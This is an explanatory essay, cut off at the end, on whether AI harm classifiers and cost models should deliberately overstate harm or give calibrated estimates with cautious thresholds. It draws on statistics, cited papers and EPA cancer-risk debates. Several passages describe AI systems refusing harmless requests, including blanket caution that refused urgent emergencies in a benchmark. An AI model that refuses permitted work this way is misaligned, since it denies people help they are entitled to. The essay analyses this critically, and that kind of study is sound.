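# Should learned limits on harm be estimated with a deliberate bias toward caution?

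## The question, and the parts of a system where caution can be added

AI systems often learn from data what they must not do. Developers collect examples of behavior, people or other models label them as harmful or harmless, and a model is trained on the labels to produce a score that estimates how harmful a new case is. The system compares this score with a threshold to decide what is allowed, and the resulting line between allowed and forbidden is the learned harm boundary. Because the score is an estimate, the system will sometimes block a harmless case (a false positive) or allow a harmful one (a false negative). Developers who are more worried about false negatives have two broad options. They can make the score as accurate as the data allow and then act on it cautiously, or they can build a score that overstates harm.

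Such scores come in several forms. A harm classifier scores requests or outputs while the system is in use and triggers a block or a fallback when the score exceeds a threshold. A cost model scores how harmful a response is, and its score is used as a constraint during training. A reward model scores how good a response is, and training adjusts the system to increase that score.

### One request, three estimates

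Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the example of 1,000 people asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to stay safe, a few may intend harm, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic concludes that telling people what to keep apart is probably fine. A demand for detailed step-by-step instructions calls for more hesitation. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe, since it can withhold information that people need.

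Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people mean harm. A harm classifier that sees only the text must give all 1,000 the same score, and the correct score is 0.02. If it gives 0.30 instead and the system refuses requests that score above 0.10, the 980 people with a decent reason to ask get no answer. Now suppose 400 of every 1,000 people who ask for the step-by-step version mean harm. If the classifier also gives that version 0.02, all 400 get the instructions.

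A cost model is used earlier, during training. The language model writes many answers to the household question, and the cost model scores each one, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Training favors helpful answers as long as the average cost stays under a limit. If the cost model rates plain safety advice almost as harmful as a recipe, even harmless answers push the average toward the limit, and the language model learns to refuse more often, probably on similar questions too. If it rates the recipe as harmless, nothing in training discourages recipes.

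For the reward model, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 by a safety score between 0 and 1. Suppose the safety advice gets a reward of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, a polite refusal gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the recipe gets 0.9 × 0 = 0. Training then favors the advice. If the safety score for the advice is mistakenly 0.2, its reward drops to 0.14 and training favors the refusal. If the safety score for the recipe is mistakenly 0.8, its reward rises to 0.72 and training favors the recipe.

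### Estimators, bias, variance and calibration

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Suppose 2% of the people who ask the household question mean harm, but the operator doesn't know this. To estimate the share, the operator could have reviewers read 100 randomly chosen conversations that start with the question, count the harmful ones and divide by 100. One sample might contain three harmful conversations and the next might contain none.

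Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value. Here the average is 2%, so the bias is zero. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.4 percentage points here, which is large relative to a true value of 2%. About one sample in eight will contain no harmful conversations. An unbiased estimator can therefore badly understate harm from a single sample, although it does not do so on average.

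A conservative estimate is deliberately biased toward overstating harm. If the reviewers add two to every count, the average estimate becomes 4%, the bias is plus two points, and the scatter stays the same. The mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, equals the squared bias plus the variance, so it rises from 1.96 to 5.96 (in squared percentage points). A biased rule can also have less total error than an unbiased one. Someone who ignored the data and always wrote "3%" would have a bias of one point, no variance and a mean squared error of 1, about half that of the unbiased rule, though the same answer would be far off on a question where the true share is 20%. Statisticians often accept some bias to reduce total error, but the dispute here is about a bias that designers choose for its direction.

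Calibration is judged across many predictions. A classifier that gives 1,000 different requests a 10% probability of being harmful is calibrated at that level if about 100 of them are harmful. It overstates harm if only 30 are, and understates it if 250 are. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. If 5% of all traffic is harmful, a classifier that gives every request a 5% probability is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between any of them.

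The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured it for nine harm classifiers. The lowest average error was 14.4% on user requests and 11.4% on model responses, and the classifiers tended to be overconfident. But an overconfident classifier can either understate or overstate harm. If it is right 90% of the time, it understates harm when it is 99% sure that requests are safe, and overstates harm when it is 99% sure that they are harmful. The calibration error is nine points in both cases, so it cannot show whether a classifier leans toward caution.

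### Scores from comparisons

Cost and reward models usually learn from comparisons: annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model that also serves to rank sports teams, turns such choices into scores. It gives each answer a score s and assumes that

P(annotators pick A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) fit both models this way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The picked response is the more helpful one for the reward model and the more harmful one for the cost model.

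The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding five points to the cost of every possible answer to the household question would leave every predicted comparison the same. Comparisons can therefore show that the recipe is worse than the safety advice, and by how much, but not whether either is acceptable. That requires a zero point, which *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets by adding labels of "safe" and "unsafe" to the comparisons. Without a zero point, calling a cost estimate too high or too low overall is meaningless.

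### Maximizing reward under a limit on cost

With a reward r and a cost c for every response, designers can state the training goal as a constrained reinforcement learning problem:

maximize the average of r, subject to the average of c ≤ d.

The requirement on c is an expected-cost constraint, and d is its limit. The standard method turns the constraint into a price. Training maximizes the average of r − λ(c − d), where the multiplier λ says how much reward one unit of cost must forfeit. After each update of the model, the procedure updates the price as well:

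new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)),

with η a small step size. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, treats this alternation as the canonical approach: λ accumulates past violations, so the pressure grows for as long as the average cost exceeds the limit.

Suppose the limit is 1, the step size is 0.5, and λ starts at zero. An average cost of 1.4 raises λ to 0.2, and an average of 1.2 in the next round raises it to 0.3. Suppose also that the recipe has reward 2 and cost 3, while the safety advice has reward 1.5 and cost 0.5. When λ is zero, training favors the recipe, 2 to 1.5. When λ is 0.3, the recipe is worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the advice 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35 (leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both), so training favors the advice. λ falls again once the average cost drops below the limit.

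The limit applies only to the average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Dai and colleagues first write the constraint for every response, then replace it with an average because the stricter version is hard to guarantee.

### Where caution can enter

A designer can bias such a system toward blocking by changing the labels or the training loss, adding a correction to the estimate, moving the threshold or constraint limit, or changing the action that follows when a case crosses the limit.

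The earliest place to add caution is in the labels. Annotators for Dai and colleagues marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, so one doubtful feature was enough to make it unsafe. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the biology classifier of its model Claude Fable 5 by rewriting the rules that define forbidden content and retraining the classifier on data that followed them. Caution in the labels is hard to see afterward because the labels define what counts as correct, so a classifier can reproduce very cautious labels without any error.

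Labeling policies differ a good deal. The Qwen3Guard classifiers (Qwen, 2025) have a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the largest classifier, strict mode matched the labels of one public set of requests much better than loose mode did, with an F1 score of 91.4 against 76.0. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) On another set, loose mode scored 81.3 and strict mode 68.8.

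A designer can add caution in training by using an asymmetric loss, which penalizes a missed harm more than a false alarm, or by changing the mix of examples. In Qwen's report, doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive, moving some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. The report later contradicts this by describing a model trained on extra safe examples as the strict one. The first account is more likely, because a classifier trained on a smaller share of harmful examples learns that harm is rarer.

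Another way to add caution is to leave training unchanged and correct its result. Chittepu and colleagues take the average estimated cost of a model's responses, add a multiple of the standard deviation, and require the sum to stay below the limit. The multiple depends on how much risk of failure the user will accept and on the number of samples. Lowering an estimated reward, or raising an estimated cost, in proportion to its uncertainty is called pessimism.

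Thresholds are the easiest part to change. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to score severity from 0 to 100 and adjusts caution through the cutoff, which is 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. The equivalent change in a cost model is to lower the limit d. Thresholds can also favor fewer false alarms over caution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) chooses its thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight.

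The last place to add caution is the action the system takes when it detects possible harm. When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, which still answers. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on a classifier that needs little compute and pass the uncertain cases in between to a larger language model. Yuan and colleagues describe training a model to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. A milder action makes each false positive less harmful, so the operator can set a stricter threshold.

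### The same boundary with the caution in different places

Suppose the designer of harm classifier A trains it for accuracy and blocks at scores of 0.10 or higher. The designer of classifier B counts every missed harm nine times as heavily in training and blocks at 0.50 or higher. If training works perfectly, the weighting multiplies the odds of harm in B's scores by nine, so a true chance of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) gets a score of 0.50.

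| True chance of harm | Score from A | Score from B | Result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (household question) | 0.02 | 0.16 | allowed |
| 8% | 0.08 | 0.44 | allowed |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.55 | blocked |
| 40% (step-by-step version) | 0.40 | 0.86 | blocked |

Users could not tell the two apart. The difference appears when someone else uses the score. If an operator mistakes B's output for a probability and sets a cautious threshold of 0.10, the system will block everything with a true chance of harm above about 1.2%, including the household question. The same equivalence holds in cost models, where adding 0.3 to every estimated cost under a limit of 1 has exactly the same effect as lowering the limit to 0.7.

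Adding caution to the harm estimates is not equivalent to lowering the limit when the amount added varies from case to case. Suppose the safety advice has an estimated harm of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an answer in an unfamiliar dialect has an estimated harm of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.7 and 1.3, so a limit of 1 admits the advice and excludes the unfamiliar answer. No single limit on the original estimates could do that, because the advice has the higher original estimate. The system could still store the estimate and its uncertainty separately and combine them only when it decides whether to allow an answer.

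The question is whether a designer who wants the learned harm boundary to err toward blocking should bias the harm estimate itself or only the decision that uses it. Those who want an accurate estimate argue that the same estimate can serve many different decisions, with thresholds, limits and actions supplying the caution each one needs. Those who want a biased estimate argue that the estimate will be inaccurate where accuracy matters most, on rare and unfamiliar cases and under training that rewards its mistakes, so caution added only at the decision comes too late or in the wrong amount.

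## The best estimate when missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Statisticians call an estimate best when it has the lowest expected loss, so the best estimate depends on the loss function. If understating harm is worse than overstating it, the best estimate is deliberately biased above the average of what one believes. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, made this point against economists who took biased forecasts as evidence that the forecasters were irrational.

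Suppose a cost model has to give an answer a single harm score. The designer doesn't know the true score y but believes it is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The designer has to pick the number x that the model will report.

### Four losses and their best estimates

Under squared error, (x − y)², the expected loss equals the variance plus the squared distance between x and the mean. The variance doesn't depend on x, so the best estimate is the mean, 2.

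Pinball loss charges a constant rate per unit of error, with a different rate on each side:

loss = α(y − x) if the estimate is too low, and (1 − α)(x − y) if it is too high.

If understating harm costs 19 times as much as overstating it, α is 0.95. To find the best x, imagine raising it slightly. Where the true score is above x, the loss falls at rate α; where it is below, the loss rises at rate 1 − α. Writing F(x) for the probability that the true score is at or below x, the expected loss changes at the rate

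(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α.

Raising x helps while F(x) is below α and hurts after that. The best estimate is therefore the point where F(x) = α, called the α-quantile. In a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the model should report 3.645.

The quantile is awkward as a harm score because it depends on how likely the truth is to exceed the estimate, but not on how far. If the worst 5% of possibilities became a hundred times worse, the best estimate under pinball loss would stay at 3.645.

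Asymmetric squared error keeps the weights α and 1 − α but squares the errors. Its best estimate is the expectile, the point at which α times the average shortfall equals (1 − α) times the average excess. Both averages run over all possibilities, with zero wherever the error is on the other side. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, treat the mean as the special case α = 1/2, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) traces the idea to Newey and Powell (1987). With α = 0.95 the expectile here is about 3.14, and it does move when the worst possibilities get worse.

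LINEX loss, which Varian introduced in 1975 in a study of real estate assessment, goes further. It is roughly linear on one side of zero and exponential on the other:

loss = b(e^(a(x − y)) − a(x − y) − 1).

The positive number b only sets the scale. The parameter a sets the direction and strength of the asymmetry, and a negative a penalizes understatement more heavily. At a = −2 and b = 1, understating by one point gives a loss of 4.4 and overstating by one point gives a loss of 1.1. For errors of three points, the losses are 396 and 5. Under pinball loss, the ratio of the two losses would be 19 for both error sizes, so LINEX suits harms that grow much worse the further one misjudges them.

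The best estimate takes three lines to derive. With b = 1, the expected loss is

e^(ax) × E[e^(−ay)] − a(x − E[y]) − 1,

where E means the average over the designer's beliefs about y. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives e^(ax) × E[e^(−ay)] = 1, and therefore

x = −(1/a) × log E[e^(−ay)].

For a normal belief with mean m and variance v, E[e^(−ay)] equals e^(−am + a²v/2), and the formula reduces to x = m − av/2. With a = −2, the estimate is the mean plus the variance, or 3.

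| Loss | Best estimate | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 2 | 2 |
| Pinball, 19 to 1 | 95% quantile | 3.645 | 2.82 |
| Asymmetric squared error, 19 to 1 | 95% expectile | 3.14 | 2.57 |
| LINEX, a = −2 | mean plus variance | 3 | 2.25 |

### A margin that shrinks as knowledge grows

The last column shows how these estimates differ from simply adding a fixed amount to every score. When the standard deviation halves, the quantile's margin above the mean also halves, and the LINEX margin falls to a quarter. Both margins are zero when the true score is known.

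A fixed offset lacks this property and can do worse than no caution at all. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, compared three forecasters: one who reports the mean, one who adds a constant that is right for average uncertainty, and one who adjusts the margin to the uncertainty of each case. Their formulas give the following expected LINEX losses for a = −2 and a constant chosen for a standard deviation of 1. (They define the error as truth minus estimate, so in their notation a has the opposite sign.)

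| Standard deviation | No offset | Fixed offset of 1 | Best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6.39 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2,980 | 404 | 8.00 |

The fixed offset has nearly twice the loss of the plain mean on the well-understood case and is far too small on the poorly understood one. A harm model that adds the same margin to every estimate will be too strict on familiar requests and too lax on unfamiliar ones.

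How far the margin can shrink depends on what the model is estimating. In Zellner's regression example, the variance has two parts: uncertainty about the coefficients, which more data reduces, and random variation in the next outcome, which more data does not reduce. Uncertainty about the coefficients is also larger for cases that differ from past ones. A score for the average harm of a type of answer could therefore lose nearly all of its margin as data accumulates, but a forecast of what one particular user will do with an answer could not. In both cases, the margin will be too small if the model understates its uncertainty. If it gives a standard deviation of 0.5 when the correct figure is 1, the LINEX margin will be a quarter of the size it should be.

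### The threshold for blocking

Most harm classifiers feed a decision with two options, and there the asymmetry can go into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_FN the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

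p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The usual reference for this rule is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a wrongful refusal has a loss of 1 and a missed harm has a loss of 99, the threshold for refusing is 0.01. The request for step-by-step instructions, at 40%, is far above it, and the household-chemicals question, with its 2% of ill-meaning users, is also above it. Allowing that question makes sense only if a missed harm is less than 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

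Both costs are differences. C_FP is how much worse it is to block a harmless request than to allow it, and C_FN is how much worse it is to allow a harmful request than to block it. If the information is easy to find and a block would stop only one misuse in ten, C_FN is a tenth of the damage. Damage of 990 then gives a threshold of 1%, whereas counting all of it would give 0.1%.

Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different baselines. A designer who counts help as a benefit when the system gives it, and again as a loss when the system refuses it, doubles the cost of a false positive. The opposite mistake is to assign no cost to a refusal. C_FP and the threshold are then both zero, and the best policy is to block everything. Elkan rules this out by requiring that a wrong decision always cost more than the right one.

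### Weighted training draws the same line

A developer can put the same cost ratio into training by counting every harmful example w times, as the designer of classifier B did with a weight of nine. To get the general formula, take a group of cases that look alike to the classifier, with a true harm probability p. With the standard logarithmic loss, a score of s gives the group an average weighted loss of

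−wp × log s − (1 − p) × log(1 − s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives wp/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), and solving for s gives

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 99, a case with p = 0.01 gets 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99) = 0.5. A developer who trains with this weight and blocks above 0.5 therefore blocks the same cases as one who trains without weights and blocks above 0.01. Elkan's version keeps all the harmful examples and only one in 99 of the harmless ones. Anyone who knows w can also invert the formula to recover p.

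The equivalence assumes that training finds the best score for every case, which deep networks often fail to do. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network labeled as dogs. A language model trained to detect paraphrases behaved similarly. The likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no training mistakes for the weights to trade off against each other.

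Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the effect with L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, but the size of the restored effect depended on the strength of the penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect faded, and that L2 regularization did not restore it when one class was rare, as harmful requests usually are. A developer who sets w to 99 may get a boundary that corresponds to some other ratio, and can learn which one only by checking scores against outcomes.

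Even when weights do take effect, they can make the classifier worse. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared training with one class weighted 99 to 1 with unweighted training followed by the formula above, on two image tasks. The unweighted method's weighted loss was 7% lower for pneumonia in chest X-rays (0.749 against 0.805, averaged over five runs), 27% lower for cat pictures, and only 1.4% lower for one lung condition. Its yes-or-no classifications were, on average, as good or slightly better.

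Their explanation is that a heavy weight pushes the scores close together. At w = 99, a true probability of 30% becomes 0.977 and one of 60% becomes 0.993, so a network gains little by learning to tell such cases apart. If only harmful examples counted, scoring everything 1 would be perfect and the network would have nothing to learn. The argument is weaker for probabilities close to zero or one, where weighting can increase the reward for learning, and most chatbot traffic has a probability of harm close to zero. But weighting still did worse on the X-rays, even though pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training data. These results come from image classifiers, so the size of the effect on harm classifiers is an open question. Adjusting the unweighted scores afterward is also essential, since Autor and colleagues found that weighted training clearly outperformed unweighted scores without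 adjustment.

### Costs that nobody can state

Few people could say how many refused chemistry questions it is worth accepting to prevent one poisoning, but they may still agree on a range. If everyone accepts that a missed harm is between 20 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between 0.5% and 4.8%. They then need to argue only about requests whose probability of harm falls between those two figures, such as the household question.

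A range also helps in choosing between classifiers. Ehm and colleagues show that every proper score for probabilities (one that rewards honest reporting) is a weighted average of the losses at all possible thresholds. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, weights all thresholds equally. Only about 4% of its weight falls on thresholds between 0.5% and 4.8%, so a classifier can have an excellent Brier score and still perform poorly where the decision is made. Comparing the candidates' losses across the disputed band avoids this problem. If one of them has the lower loss at every threshold there, the choice doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

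*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies scores that are asymmetric for small probabilities. When the score's parameter is 2, the penalty for understating a probability tenfold is about 4.8 times the penalty for overstating it tenfold, but the true probability still has the lowest expected penalty. A developer can therefore penalize underestimates of harm more heavily without making an overestimate the best answer, which is not possible with pinball or LINEX loss.

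Another approach is to set a risk budget instead of assigning costs. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) measures risk as the share of allowed cases that are in fact harmful, and an operator may find it easier to say "at most one in 1,000" than to name a cost ratio. But decisions made under a budget still imply a cost ratio. Suppose that 9,900 requests have a 0.05% chance of harm and 100 have a 4% chance. Allowing them all keeps the harmful share at 0.09%, within the budget, but allowing the 4% requests implies that a missed harm costs at most 24 times as much as a false alarm. If half of the 0.05% requests then stop coming, the share rises to 0.13% and the 4% requests have to be blocked, even though they are no more likely to be harmful than before.

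*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a "pessimistic threshold" for its classifiers, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example so that none of them gets through. This rule accepts any number of false alarms to avoid a known miss. A single odd or mislabeled example can set the threshold for everyone, and harmful requests that nobody has collected yet may still score below it and get through.

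One could also infer from a team's past forecasts how much worse it treats a missed harm than a false alarm. Zellner estimates the LINEX parameter, a, as minus twice the average forecast error divided by the average variance. If a team's harm scores have been one point too high on average, with a variance of 1, the team has acted as if a were −2. But Zellner concedes that one cannot tell from the errors alone whether they came from deliberate caution, misjudgment or an unusual period. A team that used this number in its next model might preserve an old mistake.

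### Costs that differ between users and cases

Suppose a platform for toxicologists sets the cost ratio of missed harm to false alarms at 9 to 1, and a homework service for children sets it at 99 to 1. Their thresholds are then 10% and 1%, respectively, and one calibrated classifier can serve both. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) works out such thresholds for medical classifiers and adjusts for differences in how common the condition is. A classifier trained with w = 99 could also serve both platforms, with cutoffs of 0.92 for the toxicologists and 0.5 for the children, if the operators know the weight and the formula holds.

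Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a general version. If building one user's weighting of errors into training reduces the value of learning more, then training without it is at least as good for every user, however they weigh errors. The condition can fail for common weightings, so a developer has to check it. Gans also describes a practical exception for people who find probabilities hard to use. Staff who will leave every cutoff at 0.5 are better served by a classifier with the right weighting already built in.

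Sometimes the operator cannot tell users apart and needs one threshold for all of them. Suppose a missed harm is 9 times as bad as a false alarm for half the users and 99 times as bad for the other half, and a false alarm is equally bad for both groups. The operator should then average the two ratios, which gives 54 and a threshold of 1.8%. This is much closer to the stricter group's 1% than the 5.5% from averaging the thresholds. Letting users choose their own ratio works only when they would suffer the harm themselves. If someone asks how to make a toxic gas, a refusal burdens that person, but an answer may harm a neighbor.

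The consequences of an error also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, wrongly refusing a purchase costs the bank $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and correct decisions bring small gains. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $5,000 purchase if it exceeds 2.3%. A harm classifier with a single threshold for insults and nerve agents does not account for this variation. The severity is also unknown when a request comes in. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes joint work with Zadrozny on such problems, where a system has to estimate both the probability and the cost.

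### When the cost of a missed harm has no limit

Some conceivable harms, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, are so large that the threshold formula stops being useful. If a missed harm is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. To be 95% confident that a type of request is below that level, reviewers would have to check about three million examples and find no harmful ones. No classifier has been tested that thoroughly on unfamiliar requests, so an operator following the formula must block nearly all of them. If a missed harm is treated as infinitely worse than a false alarm, the formula blocks every request whose probability of harm is above zero.

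LINEX loss has the same weakness. Its best estimate depends on the average of e^(−ay). For negative a, this average is infinite if the probability of extreme harms falls too slowly, as it does under a lognormal belief, and the best estimate is then infinite too. An expectile is finite as long as the mean is. A quantile always exists, but only because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are.

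Biasing the harm estimate upward cannot solve this problem, because the accurate estimate already leads to blocking everything. The error is more likely to be in the costs, since refusals can contribute to catastrophes too. Suppose a false alarm normally costs 1 and a pandemic costs a million. If wrongly refusing a vaccine researcher also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to stop a pandemic, that false alarm costs 101, and the threshold for refusing rises about a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. If both costs are infinite, the formula does not give a threshold.

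*SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in public safety work, tested blanket caution as a defense against attacks. The defense led Sonnet and GPT-5 to refuse essentially every urgent emergency, while the success rate of attacks changed by at most 3.7 percentage points on any model tested. GPT-5 had resisted all of the attacks without the defense, so its extra refusals prevented none. When the benchmark weighted errors by their harm, blanket caution scored worst on every model.

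A designer can also cap the loss, which keeps the rule usable, but the choice of cap can then determine whether a request is blocked. If a request has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule allows it when the cap is 10,000 times the loss from a false alarm, but blocks it when the cap is a million times that loss. Neither number comes from data. The designer is choosing how much usefulness to give up for a very small reduction in the risk of disaster, and it is better to make that choice openly in the cap than to hide it in the harm score.

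## The case for accurate probabilities and a cautious threshold

The case for an accurate harm estimate and a cautious threshold rests on three claims. First, a calibrated probability keeps the information that a decision needs. Second, how serious each of the two errors is varies from one use to another and should be weighed in the decision, not in the estimate. Third, later users cannot see caution built into an estimate or easily remove it, so they may add it a second time. If all three claims hold, developers should estimate harm as accurately as they can and leave the caution to whoever sets the threshold.

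The claim about information follows from the threshold formula, in which the request matters only through its probability of harm. An operator who has weighed the two kinds of error therefore needs only that probability from the classifier. Accurate probabilities can also be added up to estimate the number of harmful requests, which deliberately inflated scores cannot. If a system allows 10,000 requests with an average probability of 0.3%, about 30 of them should be harmful, and reviewers can check this.

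*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can depend on the weight given to each kind of error. Hu measured how often language models flag harmless text and miss harmful text. OLMo-2-7B flags 10% of harmless items and misses 54% of harmful ones, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B flags 19% and misses 9%. Suppose that 5% of a platform's content is harmful. If the two errors count equally, OLMo has the lower average weighted error, 0.12 against 0.18. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen has the lower one, 0.22 against 0.36. A developer who built either weighting into a shared score would serve operators who share that weighting and disadvantage those who need the other.

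### Caution counted twice

Suppose a developer considers a missed harm 99 times as bad as a false alarm and weights the training accordingly, so every score overstates the odds of harm by a factor of 99. The team that deploys the classifier weighs the two errors the same way, treats the score as a probability and blocks at 0.01. A score of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, so the true odds at the cutoff are 1 to 9,801 (99 × 99). The system therefore starts blocking at a true chance of harm of about 1 in 10,000, although both teams wanted 1 in 100.

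Double counting can cause many extra refusals. In a million requests, for example, 10,000 might have a 5% chance of harm, 90,000 a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the rest a chance of 1 in 100,000. The intended policy blocks 10,000 requests. The double-counted policy blocks 100,000, and only 90 of the additional 90,000 are harmful. That is almost 1,000 wrongful refusals for each harm prevented, ten times what either team would have accepted.

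Anyone who knows the weight can divide it out, but other kinds of caution cannot be undone. If a cost model reports only the 95% quantile of its probability distribution over harm, an operator cannot recover the mean from that number. A reported value of 3.645 could come from a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, or from a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

### The dispute over cautious cancer estimates

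Environmental regulators have argued for decades about whether to bias risk estimates toward caution. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risk from chemicals. At each step, its analysts tended to pick the assumption that gave the higher risk. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, used data from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal, and counted benign tumors along with malignant ones. For one measure of risk, they assumed a person spent their whole life at the most polluted spot. The officials who wrote the regulations usually saw only the resulting "plausible upper bound".

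Nichols and Zeckhauser complained mainly that this distorted priorities. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides, officials may ban B and so increase the use of A. Overstating every risk by the same factor would at least preserve the ranking. But as Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* points out, some worst cases are less plausible than others, and officials cannot correct for a distortion they do not see.

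The EPA's 1985 move to cut lead in gasoline is a real example. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead by adding more benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. For lead, it had counted only effects documented at or near current exposures, and for heart disease only those in white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison was therefore biased toward making benzene look worse relative to lead. This did no damage, because lead's estimated toll was much larger anyway (possibly 5,000 deaths a year, against fewer than four cancer cases from benzene at service stations). Further analysis also suggested that cutting lead would reduce benzene overall.

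A harm classifier can go wrong in the same way. If its developers inflate scores most where data is scarce, questions about an obscure pathogen may outrank clear threats of violence, and reviewers who have time only for the highest scores will read the wrong conversations. People may also discount scores they know are inflated. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected officials to do this with the estimates they received, using their own rough rules, which would make policy less consistent.

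They recommended reporting the range of plausible risks with a probability for each, and basing decisions on the probability-weighted average. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, that average is 1.9 in 100,000. The upper bound, 1 in 10,000, is about five times as high. A public that dreads cancer more than other causes of death can give cancer deaths more weight in the decision without overstating how many there will be.

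The best-known reply is Finkel (1994), *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, written for a National Research Council committee that could not agree on the issue. Finkel argued that the public plainly prefers unnecessary spending to unnecessary deaths, and compared regulators to a traveler who may face either no line at the airport ticket counter or a 20-minute one. The traveler plans for the long line because being ten minutes late is much worse than being ten minutes early. This is a good argument for leaving early, but it does not require a biased forecast. A traveler who knows the chance of a long line can decide when to leave, and a friend driving to the same airport with no plane to catch can use the same forecast and leave later.

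EPA staff gave the official defense of the agency's approach in *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004). They wrote that the agency has to act even though data always has gaps, and that its policy is for assessments not to "knowingly underestimate or grossly overestimate" risks. When better data isn't available, the agency fills the gaps with protective default assumptions, which the staff insisted assessors should disclose. Some of the caution comes from Congress, which requires an additional tenfold margin for infants and children when the agency limits pesticide residues in food.

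That tenfold margin is easier to defend than the cautious steps that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticized. It is written into law, and anyone who wants the underlying figure can multiply or divide by ten. In practice it works like a strict threshold, unlike the choice of the most sensitive rat strain. That choice is hidden in the third stage of an assessment, and its effect depends on how many strains researchers tested.

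### How cautious inputs compound

If a risk is the product of five factors and analysts double each one, the result is 32 times too high. This compounding is less obvious when analysts use a standard statistical margin, such as the 95th percentile, for each factor.

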